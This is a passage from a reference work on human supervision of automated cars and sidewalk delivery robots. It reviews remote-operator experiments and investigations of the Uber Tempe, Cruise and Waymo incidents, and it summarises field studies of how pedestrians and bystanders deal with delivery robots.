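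Bogg and Birrell recommend that a car send a confirmation when everything is going as expected and no message when its confidence is low. This makes good use of people's urge to act. But if the car makes a mistake with high confidence, its confirmation would discourage the only person who might have intervened.

A view from above seems to help remote operators steer around obstacles. In *Revisiting Direct Control*, Kuczma, Tadeja and Nowicki (2026) had 18 people remotely drive a real car-sized vehicle around a course of about 40 by 10 meters, with a parking space, a tight turn, an obstacle and a stop line. The researchers compared ordinary camera views, a raised view made from lidar data, and front video combined with a lidar view from above. Participants finished faster with the combination and rated it the easiest to use.

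An earlier online study with 150 people found that a bird's-eye view sometimes made it harder to detect important features. Both results can be true, because the online participants only looked at pictures, whereas the remote drivers had to judge distances on all sides of the vehicle and still had the front video. Nothing on the course moved, so the experiment could not show whether drivers who check the bird's-eye view would miss a pedestrian. The drivers sat beside the course, with a video link that added at most 25 milliseconds of delay. Most were students with little or no experience of remote driving.

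Remote operators could also receive information through touch. In the Cranfield University experiment with a vibrating vest, Wang and colleagues tested the screens alone, the vest alone with the screens switched off, and both together. When participants supervised a car, their average self-rated awareness was 21.3 with the screens alone, 23.7 with the vest alone and 25.5 with both.

Oddly, people felt more aware of traffic with the screens off. The vest signalled the exact position of each approaching car, using data from the simulation, and they had nothing else to interpret. On a real street, someone relying on the vest would not know about hazards that the sensors had missed. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that this kind of rating reflects confidence more closely than actual knowledge. The 18 participants, all students or research staff, also had unlimited time to answer. The vest may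 well help direct attention to the correct side of a screen, but confirming this would require testing what people detect and how quickly.

### Supervising several robots

Research on supervisors suggests that people tend to look where a picture stands out, where they expect something to happen, where it matters, and where they can look with little effort. Formulas such as fan-out assume instead that an operator attends to whichever robot needs help. In practice, an operator may overlook a delivery robot that has stopped halfway across a quiet street because its picture stands out less than that of a robot among pedestrians.

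*Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026) describes a tool for finding out what draws a particular operator's eyes. The operator first watches video of two robots at work, each shown from the ceiling, its head and its gripper, while an eye tracker records each shift of gaze. The operator then replays some of these shifts and explains them. A language model labels others in the same way and summarizes the operator's habits. Many participants shared some habits, while others varied between people and scenes.

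Designers could use such a profile to change how robots behave, so that one doesn't distract the operator while another is doing something risky. A company running sidewalk robots, for example, could hold the others at the curb while the operator guides one across the street.

However, Attune's two-robot setup does not test street supervision. The robots had arms and did indoor jobs, such as tidying a kitchen. Participants watched recordings, so they could not intervene, and nobody measured whether they would have prevented an accident. Zhou and colleagues left larger fleets to later work. Operators' explanations of their glances may also be guesses, since they gave them some minutes afterwards.

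The experiments with cars apply only partly to sidewalk robots. A robot at 8 km/h covers about 1.6 meters in 0.7 seconds, which is harmless on an open sidewalk but enough to miss a curb ramp. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues mention older research by Luck and colleagues on unmanned ground vehicles, in which longer delays made people slower but did not significantly worsen their driving. Delay became critical in more difficult situations, such as confined spaces.

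Video quality may be the bigger problem for sidewalk robots, because Starship's assistants see an obscured, low-resolution picture. A robot's cameras also sit low, so a parked car can hide the whole road. When a robot is at a crosswalk, its operator has to judge the speed of approaching cars from this picture, which is a different task from steering around pylons or choosing a lane. To test this usefully, researchers could have operators guide a real robot over a closed-off crossing while cars approach at known speeds, and count how often the operators choose a gap that is too short.

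### Novices and short sessions

Inexperienced participants can bias the results in either direction. Professionals know their equipment and should make fewer clumsy inputs, but they may trust the software more than a student using it for the first time.

In their interface study, Wolf and colleagues list eight earlier studies of displays for remote operators and describe the participants' experience. In the two studies where participants drove a vehicle, miniature in one and simulated in the other, they had no experience. Working operators and control center staff mostly gave interviews or clicked through mock-ups. The 36 people in Wolf and colleagues' own online test also clicked through a mock-up, made from photographs of a drive of about 50 meters. Mock-ups can reveal confusing screens but not the consequences of responding too late.

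Session length limits the results even more. The Coventry participants watched for about an hour in total, in 15-minute blocks, and the ROADS sessions took 80 minutes, including training and questionnaires. Short, eventful trials avoid most of the vigilance decrement, so they probably overstate how well people watch over a whole shift. They are much less misleading about event-driven assistants, whose tasks are also short.

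### Can remote staff replace people in the vehicle?

In *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?*, Bogg, Birrell and two Coventry colleagues (2026) review research on remote operation. They criticize an assumption behind much of the industry's planning, that remote operators can easily take over from standby drivers and safety officers inside the vehicle. Some commercial plans would assign one person more than 30 vehicles, several times as many as the Coventry participants could watch well.

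The review argues that remote operation is a fundamentally different task from driving in the vehicle. The operator's attention is split, the connection is slow and sometimes unreliable, and the work has changed. These problems reduce situation awareness, increase workload and leave less chance to intervene in time. The review therefore examines under what conditions companies should use remote operation at all, and which remote jobs they should limit or avoid.

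In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman sees the industry's talk of remote assistance as a way to avoid accountability for removing safety drivers too early. He also points to a financial motive, since a safety driver can look after only one vehicle.

Companies with event-driven support can reply that software, rather than remote assistants, replaces their safety drivers. If that is right, the assistants' slow reactions are irrelevant, and the ratio of 30 vehicles per person matters only because it affects how long the queue for help gets.

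This reply is sound as far as it goes, but it means that removing the driver is safe only if errors the car doesn't recognize have become rare enough without a human check. No experiment with remote operators can establish that. The assistant's own work can also cause harm. Koopman notes that Waymo's assistants apparently help decide what color a traffic light is, and even a calm assistant could give a wrong answer that sends a car into cross traffic.

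The Coventry argument is strongest against remote monitoring meant to prevent collisions. All the experimental evidence on that task supports it, including the delays and the operators' dependence on the car's own messages. The argument is weaker against having operators answer questions from a vehicle that has stopped in a safe place, which even novices did fairly well.

### Getting involved earlier

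The Newcastle experiment offers some support for Feng and colleagues' proposal of proactive remote operation, in which operators follow vehicles more closely before a request comes. Drivers who had been watching their truck responded more than five seconds sooner than those who had been reading, but each driver had only one truck to watch.

Other results cast doubt on the proposal. Coventry's participants intervened needlessly when supervising only three cars, and closer involvement could encourage the same habit. They also valued clear messages but found too many distracting, so the extra information the proposal would give operators could be counterproductive. Shi and colleagues' objection to monitoring in general also applies, because operators told to anticipate trouble still need to know what kind to look for.

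Staffing is another obstacle. In the earlier example of 3,000 cars, 36 operators on duty could answer all the requests on an ordinary day, but watching the whole fleet would take 600 if each person can watch five cars. Watching cars only in places where trouble is likely would take fewer operators. If 2% of the fleet were in such places at any moment, 60 cars would need watching, which would take 12 operators at five cars each or 60 at one car each.

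According to NC State, the researchers still want to learn, among other things, how many vehicles an operator can monitor safely, how long a shift can be before attention fades, and which information helps most. A good test would compare proactive and event-driven operators over several hours, with rare failures that the car sometimes doesn't report. It would have to count needless interventions as well as missed failures, because an operator who steps in early and often will look attentive in a test that counts only misses.

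## Investigations of road incidents with a human supervisor

After an incident on a public road, investigators have to reconstruct what the software did, what the person could see and how much time there was to react, whereas researchers who stage a failure know in advance what will go wrong. Automated cars make this easier than ordinary cars do because they record their sensor data and their software's decisions, and some also film the person at the wheel.

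### Tempe: a safety driver looking down

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide street in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo SUV, was running Uber's unfinished ADS with a safety driver at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal blame, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash. The timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

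| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the woman | Looks down toward the center console |
| 5.6 | Detects her about 350 feet ahead and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "other" and "vehicle"; predicts that she is standing still or moving along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, outside the car's path | Looking down |
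| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds back braking for one second | Looking down |
| 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off as the driver takes over | Starts to steer, at 39 mph |

The software detected the woman in good time but never correctly predicted her path. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded her previous positions, so it kept treating her as a new object even though she was crossing the road steadily. Uber's engineers had also not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although the company's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and safety drivers routinely encountered such pedestrians.

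Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before braking hard in an emergency, because false alarms might otherwise make it brake violently. Uber was relying on the safety driver to take over during the delay, but the car gave no signal when the delay began. If the hardest braking that Uber allowed could no longer prevent a collision after that second, the car sounded an alert and slowed down gently. In this crash, the alert sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact, although the car had detected the emergency earlier.

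The Volvo also came with collision warning and automatic braking. Uber switched these off during automated driving, partly because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with the factory systems on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle testing organization, got broadly similar results with a dummy on a closed course.

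The safety driver had been inattentive throughout the trip. She spent 34% of her driving time on public roads looking down toward the bottom of the console, where she had put her phone, and she looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. Her phone was streaming a television show the whole time. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet recorded no input from her.

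### How long an attentive driver would have had

The car's own video misleadingly makes the crash look almost unavoidable, because the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. Police returned four nights later, at the same hour, and drove the car slowly toward an officer in similar clothes holding a bicycle. The officer at the wheel could see the other from 637 feet away.

The NTSB accepted that even an attentive driver might not have noticed the woman until the car left a curve, 3.9 seconds before impact. It estimated that such a driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. The lower figure looks cautious, because the NTSB apparently subtracted the 2.1 seconds that the car needs to stop. A car braking that hard covers only about 22 meters, which it would cover in a little over a second at its original speed. The driver would therefore have had nearly three seconds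 after the curve to start braking.

That should have been enough time for most people. In experiments, the average takeover time is 2.25 seconds when a collision is close. The time available would not have been enough for everyone, since more than a quarter of the drivers on the Swedish test track hit an object even though they were looking at it about three seconds before impact. A driver who braked half a second too late in Tempe would still have hit the woman at about 30 mph. The NTSB concluded only that an attentive driver would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

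### The missing colleague

Until the fall of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. The driver watched the road while the passenger noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made the notes easier to enter and gave both jobs to the driver, which let it run more cars with the same staff. In the NTSB's view, the change removed a layer of protection and gave the driver more to do, including a task that required looking away from the road.

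The mere presence of a colleague whose job was to look for problems would probably have made it hard to watch a show for 40 minutes.

Uber could have noticed the habit without a second person, because a camera filmed every driver. The drivers' supervisors rarely watched the videos, and usually did so only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 drivers who had broken the rule against using phones, and dismissed nine of them. The true number of offenders may have been much higher, since the supervisors checked so seldom. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed videos of the driver in the Tempe crash. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

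The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the driver's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of drivers and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors. It also cited Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the pedestrian, who had crossed outside a crosswalk with a high level of methamphetamine in her blood.

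When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in the car and left the Volvo's emergency braking on. It added a camera system that alerted the crew and sent a report to a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds, and it limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. Uber made these changes together and tested on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, so it is impossible to tell from its later record which of them helped.

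### Was the driver a moral crumple zone?

In 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020, a grand jury indicted the safety driver for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) offers a metaphor for this outcome. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In this metaphor, the human operator absorbs the blame for an accident and so protects the reputation of the technology, despite having only limited control over what it did. A column in The Observer applied the idea to the Uber driver, the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and the pilots of an Air France plane that crashed.

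The term fits only if the driver had little control and blame shifted to her from the people who designed and ran the system. The first condition fits the case poorly, because she had a steering wheel, a brake pedal and an unobstructed view, and she could have put the phone away. Her employer had banned phones, trained her for three weeks and practiced encounters with jaywalkers on a closed course.

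Her defenders are more convincing when they blame the design of the job. Uber asked her to sit alone at night and watch a machine that usually worked, a task people are known to do badly. It had removed the second operator, disabled the car's factory-installed automatic emergency braking, and left no realistic chance of catching a driver who stopped watching. An employer that sets up a job this way should expect some drivers to stop watching, even if it can't predict which ones.

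The NTSB and the prosecutors assigned blame differently. The NTSB listed the driver first but devoted most of its findings about the crash to Uber, which did little to protect the company's reputation. In the criminal case, only the driver was held to account. Elish's concept therefore fits the prosecution better than the investigation, but only in part, because the driver was at fault even though she was not the only one. A clearer example would be a safety driver who watched the road attentively but, like the drivers in Sweden, expected the car to brake, and was then charged for reacting too late.

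### San Francisco: the car moved before anyone could advise it

A robotaxi run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. Nobody was aboard, and Cruise's remote assistants worked from a center in Arizona. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its response and the engineering consultancy Exponent to analyze the crash.

A human driver hit a woman who was crossing against the signal, and the impact threw her in front of the Cruise car in the next lane. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from both investigations.

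| Seconds after the Cruise car hit her | Car | Remote assistants |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hits her at 18.6 mph | Not connected |
| 1.78 | Stops | Not connected |
| 1.83 | Starts to pull over with her underneath | Not connected |
| Up to 5 | Still moving | Connect to live video and sound |
| 5.8 | Detects a wheel problem and begins to stop | Connected |
| 8.8 | Stops for good after about 20 feet | Connected |

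The car moved again because of two errors. Its lidar detected only the woman's raised leg just before the impact, so the software classified the collision as a side impact. Cruise had programmed the car to respond to side impacts by pulling over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane, but an error in its map put the edge of the lane in the wrong place. It paused for a twentieth of a second, then drove on to reach a minimal risk condition.

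It is uncertain what the remote assistants understood. A Cruise employee interviewed them more than a week later. According to the interview notes, one had seen the woman land on the hood and could see and hear bumps, and another had seen that the car was already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel tried to interview both, but one declined and the other did not reply. Fortune (2024) reported that the investigation could not establish exactly what the team had seen. Koopman thinks the staff seemed to know about the dragging almost at once. The notes don't quite support that, because a person can see a car pull over and hear bumps without realizing that someone is trapped underneath.

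Even an assistant who fully understood what had happened would have responded too late. If the assistant had connected five seconds after the impact and taken 2.9 seconds to respond, as the attentive remote drivers in the Newcastle experiment did, the response would have come at 7.9 seconds, when the car was already slowing and would stop in less than a second. The wheel problem, caused by the woman's body resisting the car's motion, did more to end the dragging than any person could have.

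Without it, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. At 7.7 mph, its top speed during the maneuver, the remaining 80 feet would have taken about seven seconds, long enough for a remote command to stop the car sooner.

Time and authority were the first conditions for meaningful oversight to fail. The remote assistants connected quickly, but the software had already decided to move and did not need their approval. Koopman argues that a car should wait for a remote assistant after a collision, even if it blocks traffic. This seems right when the car has just hit something it cannot identify. Cruise had faced heavy criticism for cars that blocked streets, and Koopman suspects this encouraged its engineers to get cars out of the way quickly.

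Koopman also argues that a safety driver in the car could have prevented the dragging and perhaps the impact. The claim about the dragging is strong, since even Exponent, which was working for Cruise, agreed that an alert human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. The claim about the impact is weaker because the woman landed in the lane only 0.78 seconds before the car hit her, too late for almost any human driver to respond. A driver could have avoided hitting her only by slowing earlier, when she was stranded in the next lane with a car coming toward her. Some drivers would have done so, but Exponent thought that a reasonable driver would probably not have avoided the collision.

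### After the impact

Remote staff can still help after a crash by calling an ambulance and telling others what they saw. Cruise's staff did this poorly. A bystander called 911 two minutes after the crash, and Koopman found no indication that Cruise or its contractors ever called. When firefighters arrived, they used the car's communication link to ask the remote center to keep the car still.

Cruise first classified the crash as minor because its remote assistance team had described it that way. At 3:45 the next morning, an engineer worked out from technical data that the car had dragged the woman. The Arizona center had received that data within seconds of the crash. Quinn Emanuel found no sign that anyone at Cruise spoke to the remote assistants until internal interviews on October 10 and 12. By then, Cruise had briefed regulators without pointing out the dragging. California suspended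 Cruise's permits on October 24.

On January 23, 2026, a nine-year-old ran into the street from between stopped cars near a school in Santa Monica, California. An empty Waymo robotaxi traveling at 17 mph braked but hit the child. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car came to rest in its lane. A remote assistant in Michigan called 911 and only later directed the car to the curb, where it stayed until the police came. The child reported minor injuries.

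This is close to the order of events Koopman recommends. The situation was also much easier because the child had got up and walked to the curb, so nobody was hidden under the car. A remote assistant could not have prevented the first impact in either crash.

### Austin: a wrong answer to a good question

The school bus case mentioned at the start of this reference involved no crash, but it is the clearest record so far of a remote assistant's mistake. On January 12, 2026, at about 7:55 in the morning, a bus stopped on a five-lane street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students. It flashed its red lights and extended two stop arms. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the sequence:

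1. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped. It was the first vehicle to do so.
2. Three cars with human drivers passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car sent its remote assistance center the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth human driver passed the bus, in the lane next to the Waymo car.
5. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

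Most of the conditions for meaningful oversight were met. The car had alerted the assistant and was standing still, so there was time to look, and the assistant's answer determined what the car did next. Only the assistant's judgment failed, and the NTSB has not yet explained why or described what the assistant could see. Perhaps the image was unclear, or the traffic passing the bus made it look as though the signals were off.

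The wording of the question may also have contributed. It combines two questions, so a "No" could mean that the vehicle is not a school bus or that its signals are not active. Separate questions would have made a hasty answer less likely and easier to check.

Waymo's software can reject an assistant's advice if it conflicts with what the car detects, such as a cyclist in the suggested path. In Austin, the car requested help because its software could not interpret the signals with confidence, so it had no firm conclusion with which to overrule the assistant. The software is therefore least able to catch an assistant's mistake about the uncertainty that led to the request.

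It could still have been more cautious about acting on the answer. Suppose the software puts the chance of active signals at 60%, and assistants answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

(0.6 × 0.02) / (0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.98) ≈ 3%

Software that follows the more likely answer would drive on. But the car should wait if passing a loading bus is more than about 33 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily, and most parents would say it is far worse than that. If a second assistant independently gave the same answer, the chance that the bus is loading would fall to about 0.06%. In practice, two people looking at the same unclear picture might well make the same mistake, so it would be safer to wait for the bus to move or for a better view.

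The assistant in Michigan answered one question about a scene in another state and had no brake pedal, so blaming that person alone would come closer to Elish's moral crumple zone than blaming the driver in Tempe would.

### What has happened since

Austin's school district had recorded at least two dozen such violations by Waymo cars when the NTSB opened its investigation in January 2026, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Waymo replied that none had led to a collision and that it was confident its cars perform better around school buses than human drivers do. It also praised the district for reporting a drop in violations by human drivers from over 10,000 a year. These totals do not show whether Waymo's cars or human drivers are safer, because they do not account for how many buses each group encountered.

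Waymo had already recalled the software. It told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, that it had finished updating its cars on November 17, 2025, eight weeks before the assistant's wrong answer. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the update was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

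It is not clear how many of these incidents involved a remote assistant. The number matters because a software update that teaches cars to recognize stop arms would not prevent a remote assistant from wrongly telling a car that there are none. The NTSB's March 2026 account is preliminary, and the agency expected its investigation to take 12 to 14 months, so findings on the cause are unlikely before early 2027.

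### Tesla: crashes during remote driving

Tesla robotaxis have crashed during remote driving in July 2025, January 2026 and May 2026.

At Tesla's 10 mph limit for remote driving, a 2,200 kg car has about 22 kJ of kinetic energy, a tenth of what it has at 50 km/h but about 25 times as much as a 100 kg delivery robot at its top speed. If the video and controls add half a second of delay, the car travels 2.2 meters before it responds and about 1.4 meters more while braking. That total of about 3.6 meters is much more room than an operator has when steering around something a meter from the bumper.

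A safety monitor in the passenger seat can judge such distances better than the remote driver. However, the monitor can only stop the car, and must first decide whether the remote driver has noticed the obstacle. Each may assume that the other is in control of the situation.

Tesla's operators may take over only at 2 mph or less, so the car should have been stationary or barely moving when the remote driver took control. Judging whether remote driving is worthwhile means comparing the harm from crashes after a takeover with the trouble of leaving cars where they are until a crew arrives. Three crashes are not enough for that comparison, which also requires the number of times operators drove cars out of trouble safely.

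### San Francisco again: correct answers that came too late

On December 20, 2025, a power failure cut off about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and left traffic lights dark across much of the city. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a remote assistant that it was safe to proceed. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They sent so many requests at about the same time that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service during the outage.

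The assistants failed only by responding too late, and there is no reason to think they judged the intersections badly. The delay came from how many requests arrived at once, not from how quickly each assistant worked. As the earlier queueing example showed, a staff that copes easily with an ordinary day can fall far behind when hundreds of requests arrive together.

Waymo said it had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. It decided to give its cars information about power failures so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. This should shorten the queue of confirmation requests, but it also removes a human check in conditions where other drivers behave unpredictably.

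The Austin case seems to call for the opposite remedy, since a second opinion might have kept the car from passing the bus. One car waiting another minute behind a school bus inconveniences a few drivers, whereas hundreds of cars waiting at dark intersections can block streets that fire engines need. A company could therefore use both remedies, requiring more confirmation for rare questions with serious consequences and less for questions that may come from a whole fleet at once.

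### Successful interventions leave no report

These cases show how supervision can fail but not how often it does. If one fleet's software made 100 dangerous errors and its safety drivers caught 99, and another's made two and its drivers caught one, each fleet would have one crash. The two investigations might look identical, although the first group of drivers prevented 99% of the crashes and the second only half.

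Incident records rarely include crashes that a human supervisor prevented, but Uber's contain one possible example. The NTSB lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in automated mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. In one of the others, an oncoming vehicle entered the test car's lane, and the safety driver took over, steered away and hit a parked car. The driver may well have prevented a head-on collision, but the event is on the list only because the test car hit the parked car.

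Case reports also miss harmless mistakes. Investigators could reconstruct the Austin case because the school bus carried cameras that film passing vehicles. If an assistant wrongly tells a car that a lane is open and no one is in the lane, no bus camera records the error. Case reports therefore undercount both the crashes that human supervisors prevent and the bad advice they give, and the reports do not show which omission is larger.

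Investigators also know where to look. The woman's legs were visible in one of the Cruise car's side cameras from the impact until the car's final stop. An investigator who replays the nine camera views knowing that she is under the car will quickly spot her legs. An assistant who had connected only seconds earlier would have had to pick out the right view without knowing there was anything to find.

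Much of the evidence comes from the companies under investigation. Exponent relied on data that Cruise provided, and the published version of its analysis has many redactions. Stanford CIS pointed out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and that the firm's report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but not General Motors'. The missing testimony of the remote assistants is a bigger gap for the question of supervision. The NTSB is independent and had Uber's full recordings from the trip, which makes Tempe the best documented of these cases. It is also the oldest, and involves a type of supervision that robotaxi companies are trying to eliminate.

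Companies hold some of the missing information. After each takeover, Uber's tablet showed the driver two icons for ten seconds, one for a potentially hazardous situation and one for odd but harmless behavior by the car. Counting the potentially hazardous situations would be a first step toward measuring what safety drivers prevent. But the count would depend on drivers' snap judgments, and some of those situations would have ended safely if the driver had done nothing.

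## Field studies, interviews and incidents with sidewalk robots

Sidewalk robots seldom crash badly enough to attract federal investigators. Most evidence about how they behave in public comes from researchers who filmed them, walked beside them or interviewed the people who run them. These researchers could see what happened on the sidewalk, but rarely what a remote operator saw or did at the time.

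### Near misses on a campus

Starship has operated robots at Northern Arizona University since March 2019, starting with 30. In *Evaluation of Sidewalk Autonomous Delivery Robot Interactions with Pedestrians and Bicyclists*, Gehrke, Russo and colleagues (2022) measured how close these robots came to pedestrians and cyclists on the paths. With funding from the US Department of Transportation, they mounted cameras about ten feet up at ten busy sites, recorded for five days in fall 2021, and reviewed 187 hours of video from mealtimes and class changes.

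Crashes are too rare to study in five days, so Gehrke and colleagues counted near misses instead, using a surrogate safety measure called post-encroachment time. This is the time between one user leaving the place where two paths cross and the other arriving there. If a robot rolls off that spot and a pedestrian steps onto it one second later, the post-encroachment time is one second. The researchers left out gaps of more than five seconds and encounters that people had started on purpose.

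| Gap | Category | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 seconds | Dangerous conflict | 38 | 2 |
| Over 1.5 and up to 3 seconds | Moderate conflict | 54 | 12 |
| Over 3 and up to 5 seconds | Normal interaction | 77 | 9 |

In 12 of the 38 dangerous conflicts with pedestrians, the gap between the robot and the person was zero, meaning either that they collided or that part of the person's body was directly above the robot. The published count combines the two cases.

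The cameras recorded a dangerous conflict about once every five hours. Based on the average traffic counts, and assuming each site supplied the same amount of video, that is roughly one conflict for every 75 passing robots, or one for every 2,000 pedestrians.

The label "dangerous" overstates the risk in many of these conflicts. The 1.5-second limit comes from research on cyclists and turning vehicles, and a robot at 4 mph does far less harm than a car. People on a crowded path also routinely pass within 1.5 seconds of one another, and the study did not count those encounters for comparison. The figures are more useful for showing where robots get in people's way than for estimating injuries.

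Conflicts clustered where paths met and on narrow paths, with no markings to show who should go where. The odds of a more serious conflict were nearly six times as high when the robot reached the crossing point first. With only 201 encounters, including nine with scooter riders and others, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 13. Conflicts tended to be milder when a person and the robot met head-on, probably because the person saw the robot coming.

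Pedestrians on a path have almost none of the lanes, signals and right-of-way rules that drivers have, so they settle each encounter as it happens. In the study by Gehrke and colleagues, two thirds of the pedestrians swerved, stopped or changed speed. The researchers did not record whether a remote operator was connected, but an operator could seldom have helped. A robot's low speed gives an operator time to deal with distant obstacles, but not with somebody who steps across its path at close range.

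### Who makes way

For *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets* (2024), Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti followed Starship robots through Milton Keynes and Northampton in England and filmed them for about 12 hours. Most people paid the robots little attention but still made room for them. Two pedestrians walking side by side fell into single file and squeezed past a lamppost. A window cleaner stopped work to clear the sidewalk. A restaurant worker pulled back a trolley and waited for the robot to pass before putting down a traffic cone.

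Pelikan and colleagues call this accommodation work. People do it for each other too, but a person would usually return the favor by hurrying past the window cleaner, while the robot seemed to slow down.

One robot braked for no apparent reason, so sharply that its back wheels left the ground, and a pedestrian walking behind almost tripped over it. Braking is a sensible default when somebody is in front of a robot, but it can endanger people behind, whom an operator watching only the front camera would not see.

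For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, Cheon and Shin (2025) spent a week in each of two Seoul districts walking alongside delivery robots. When a person was in the way, a robot sounded a horn or played a recorded request to pass, but it steered silently around dogs, boxes and other robots. In the crowded business district, people walked fast and seldom looked down, so the knee-high robots often came close to hitting someone.

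These observations make it harder to say how independently a robot works. If a robot completes a trip because a window cleaner stepped aside and a courier moved a cart, the company will probably record no human help.

### Bystanders as unpaid helpers

The City of Pittsburgh tested Kiwibot's 34-pound robots from July to December 2021, with no more than three running at once. Residents placed only nine orders, so Kiwibot simulated another 1,400 trips with empty robots. At first a handler stayed near each robot, and later only a remote operator monitored it. For *Sharing the Sidewalk* (2023), Weinberg, Dwyer and colleagues observed 25 hours of operation and saw robots get stuck on cracks, in a grate and in the strip beside the sidewalk.

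Kiwibot staff in the neighborhood freed some of the stuck robots, and passers-by freed others. One woman studied a robot's wheels for about a minute, lifted it out and patted it. A construction worker raised a vacuum hose lying across the sidewalk so a robot could pass underneath. Other people did nothing, and one man posed his dog for a photo beside a stuck robot.

Toward the end of the pilot, a stuck robot sounded a siren and showed the words "HELP ME" on its screen. A woman on the phone came over, read the message and pushed the robot out of a grate with her foot. Weinberg and colleagues think the text was clearer than the siren, which people could take as a warning to keep away.

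People in online videos were also unsure what to do. *Understanding the Interaction between Delivery Robots and Other Road and Sidewalk Users* (Yu, Hoggenmüller and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 117 TikTok videos of delivery robots. In one, a scooter blocked a robot's path, and the person filming asked two other pedestrians whether they should help. In another, a pedestrian pressed the button at a crossing for a robot that could not press it. The study can't show how often robots need such help, because the researchers found the videos by searching for delivery robots together with the words "lost" or "why".

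Bystanders who free a robot do part of a field handler's job without pay. Unlike a remote operator, they are already there, can see the whole scene and can use their hands. But nobody has trained them or told them whether the robot is about to move, and they may have to bend down beside traffic. Lifting a Starship robot, which weighs more than twice as much as Kiwibot's, could also injure someone's back.

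Weinberg and colleagues ask whether a robot that appeals for help manipulates the people who pass it. They also describe earlier research in Estonia, where robots often got stuck in snow and some people on social media complained that helpers were giving delivery companies free labor. Relying on passersby is also a safety risk, because they don't have to help and there may be nobody around at night.

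Some people are hostile to the robots. In the 17 incidents with outsiders recorded during the Pittsburgh pilot, seven people kicked a robot and three flipped one over or threw it into a dumpster. The incidents also included one collision with a vehicle and one with a seated café customer. Weinberg and colleagues saw no collisions or near misses themselves, probably because the streets were quiet and the robots stopped whenever somebody came close. At the campus rate, 25 hours of observation would have produced about five dangerous conflicts, but the Pittsburgh observers judged near misses by eye rather than timing the gaps.

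### What operators say about their work

Researchers at the University of Haifa and the Australian research agency CSIRO interviewed 15 people in the delivery robot industry in five countries for *Navigating the Last Mile* (2025). Some of the interviewees were not operators and were describing other people's work.

One interviewee said that switching between robots takes a great deal of concentration because nothing carries over from the previous session. Another pointed out that an operator can gain control of a robot without understanding its situation. An operator who serves a whole fleet may face this cold start many times per shift.

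Operators typically see a map and video from the front, back and both sides of the robot. Interviewees wanted to be able to choose and adjust the views, and many wanted a camera inside the cargo compartment. The researchers recommend keeping the front camera, the map and the robot's status always visible, and letting operators hide the rest. The recommendation fits Mutzenich's finding that an extra rear-view picture reduced people's awareness of a scene. Operators need a rear camera to back away from a curb, but it gives someone who has just connected one more thing to look at.

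Cost limits what operators can see. According to one interviewee, companies fit as few sensors as possible to commercial robots and won't add any just for remote driving.

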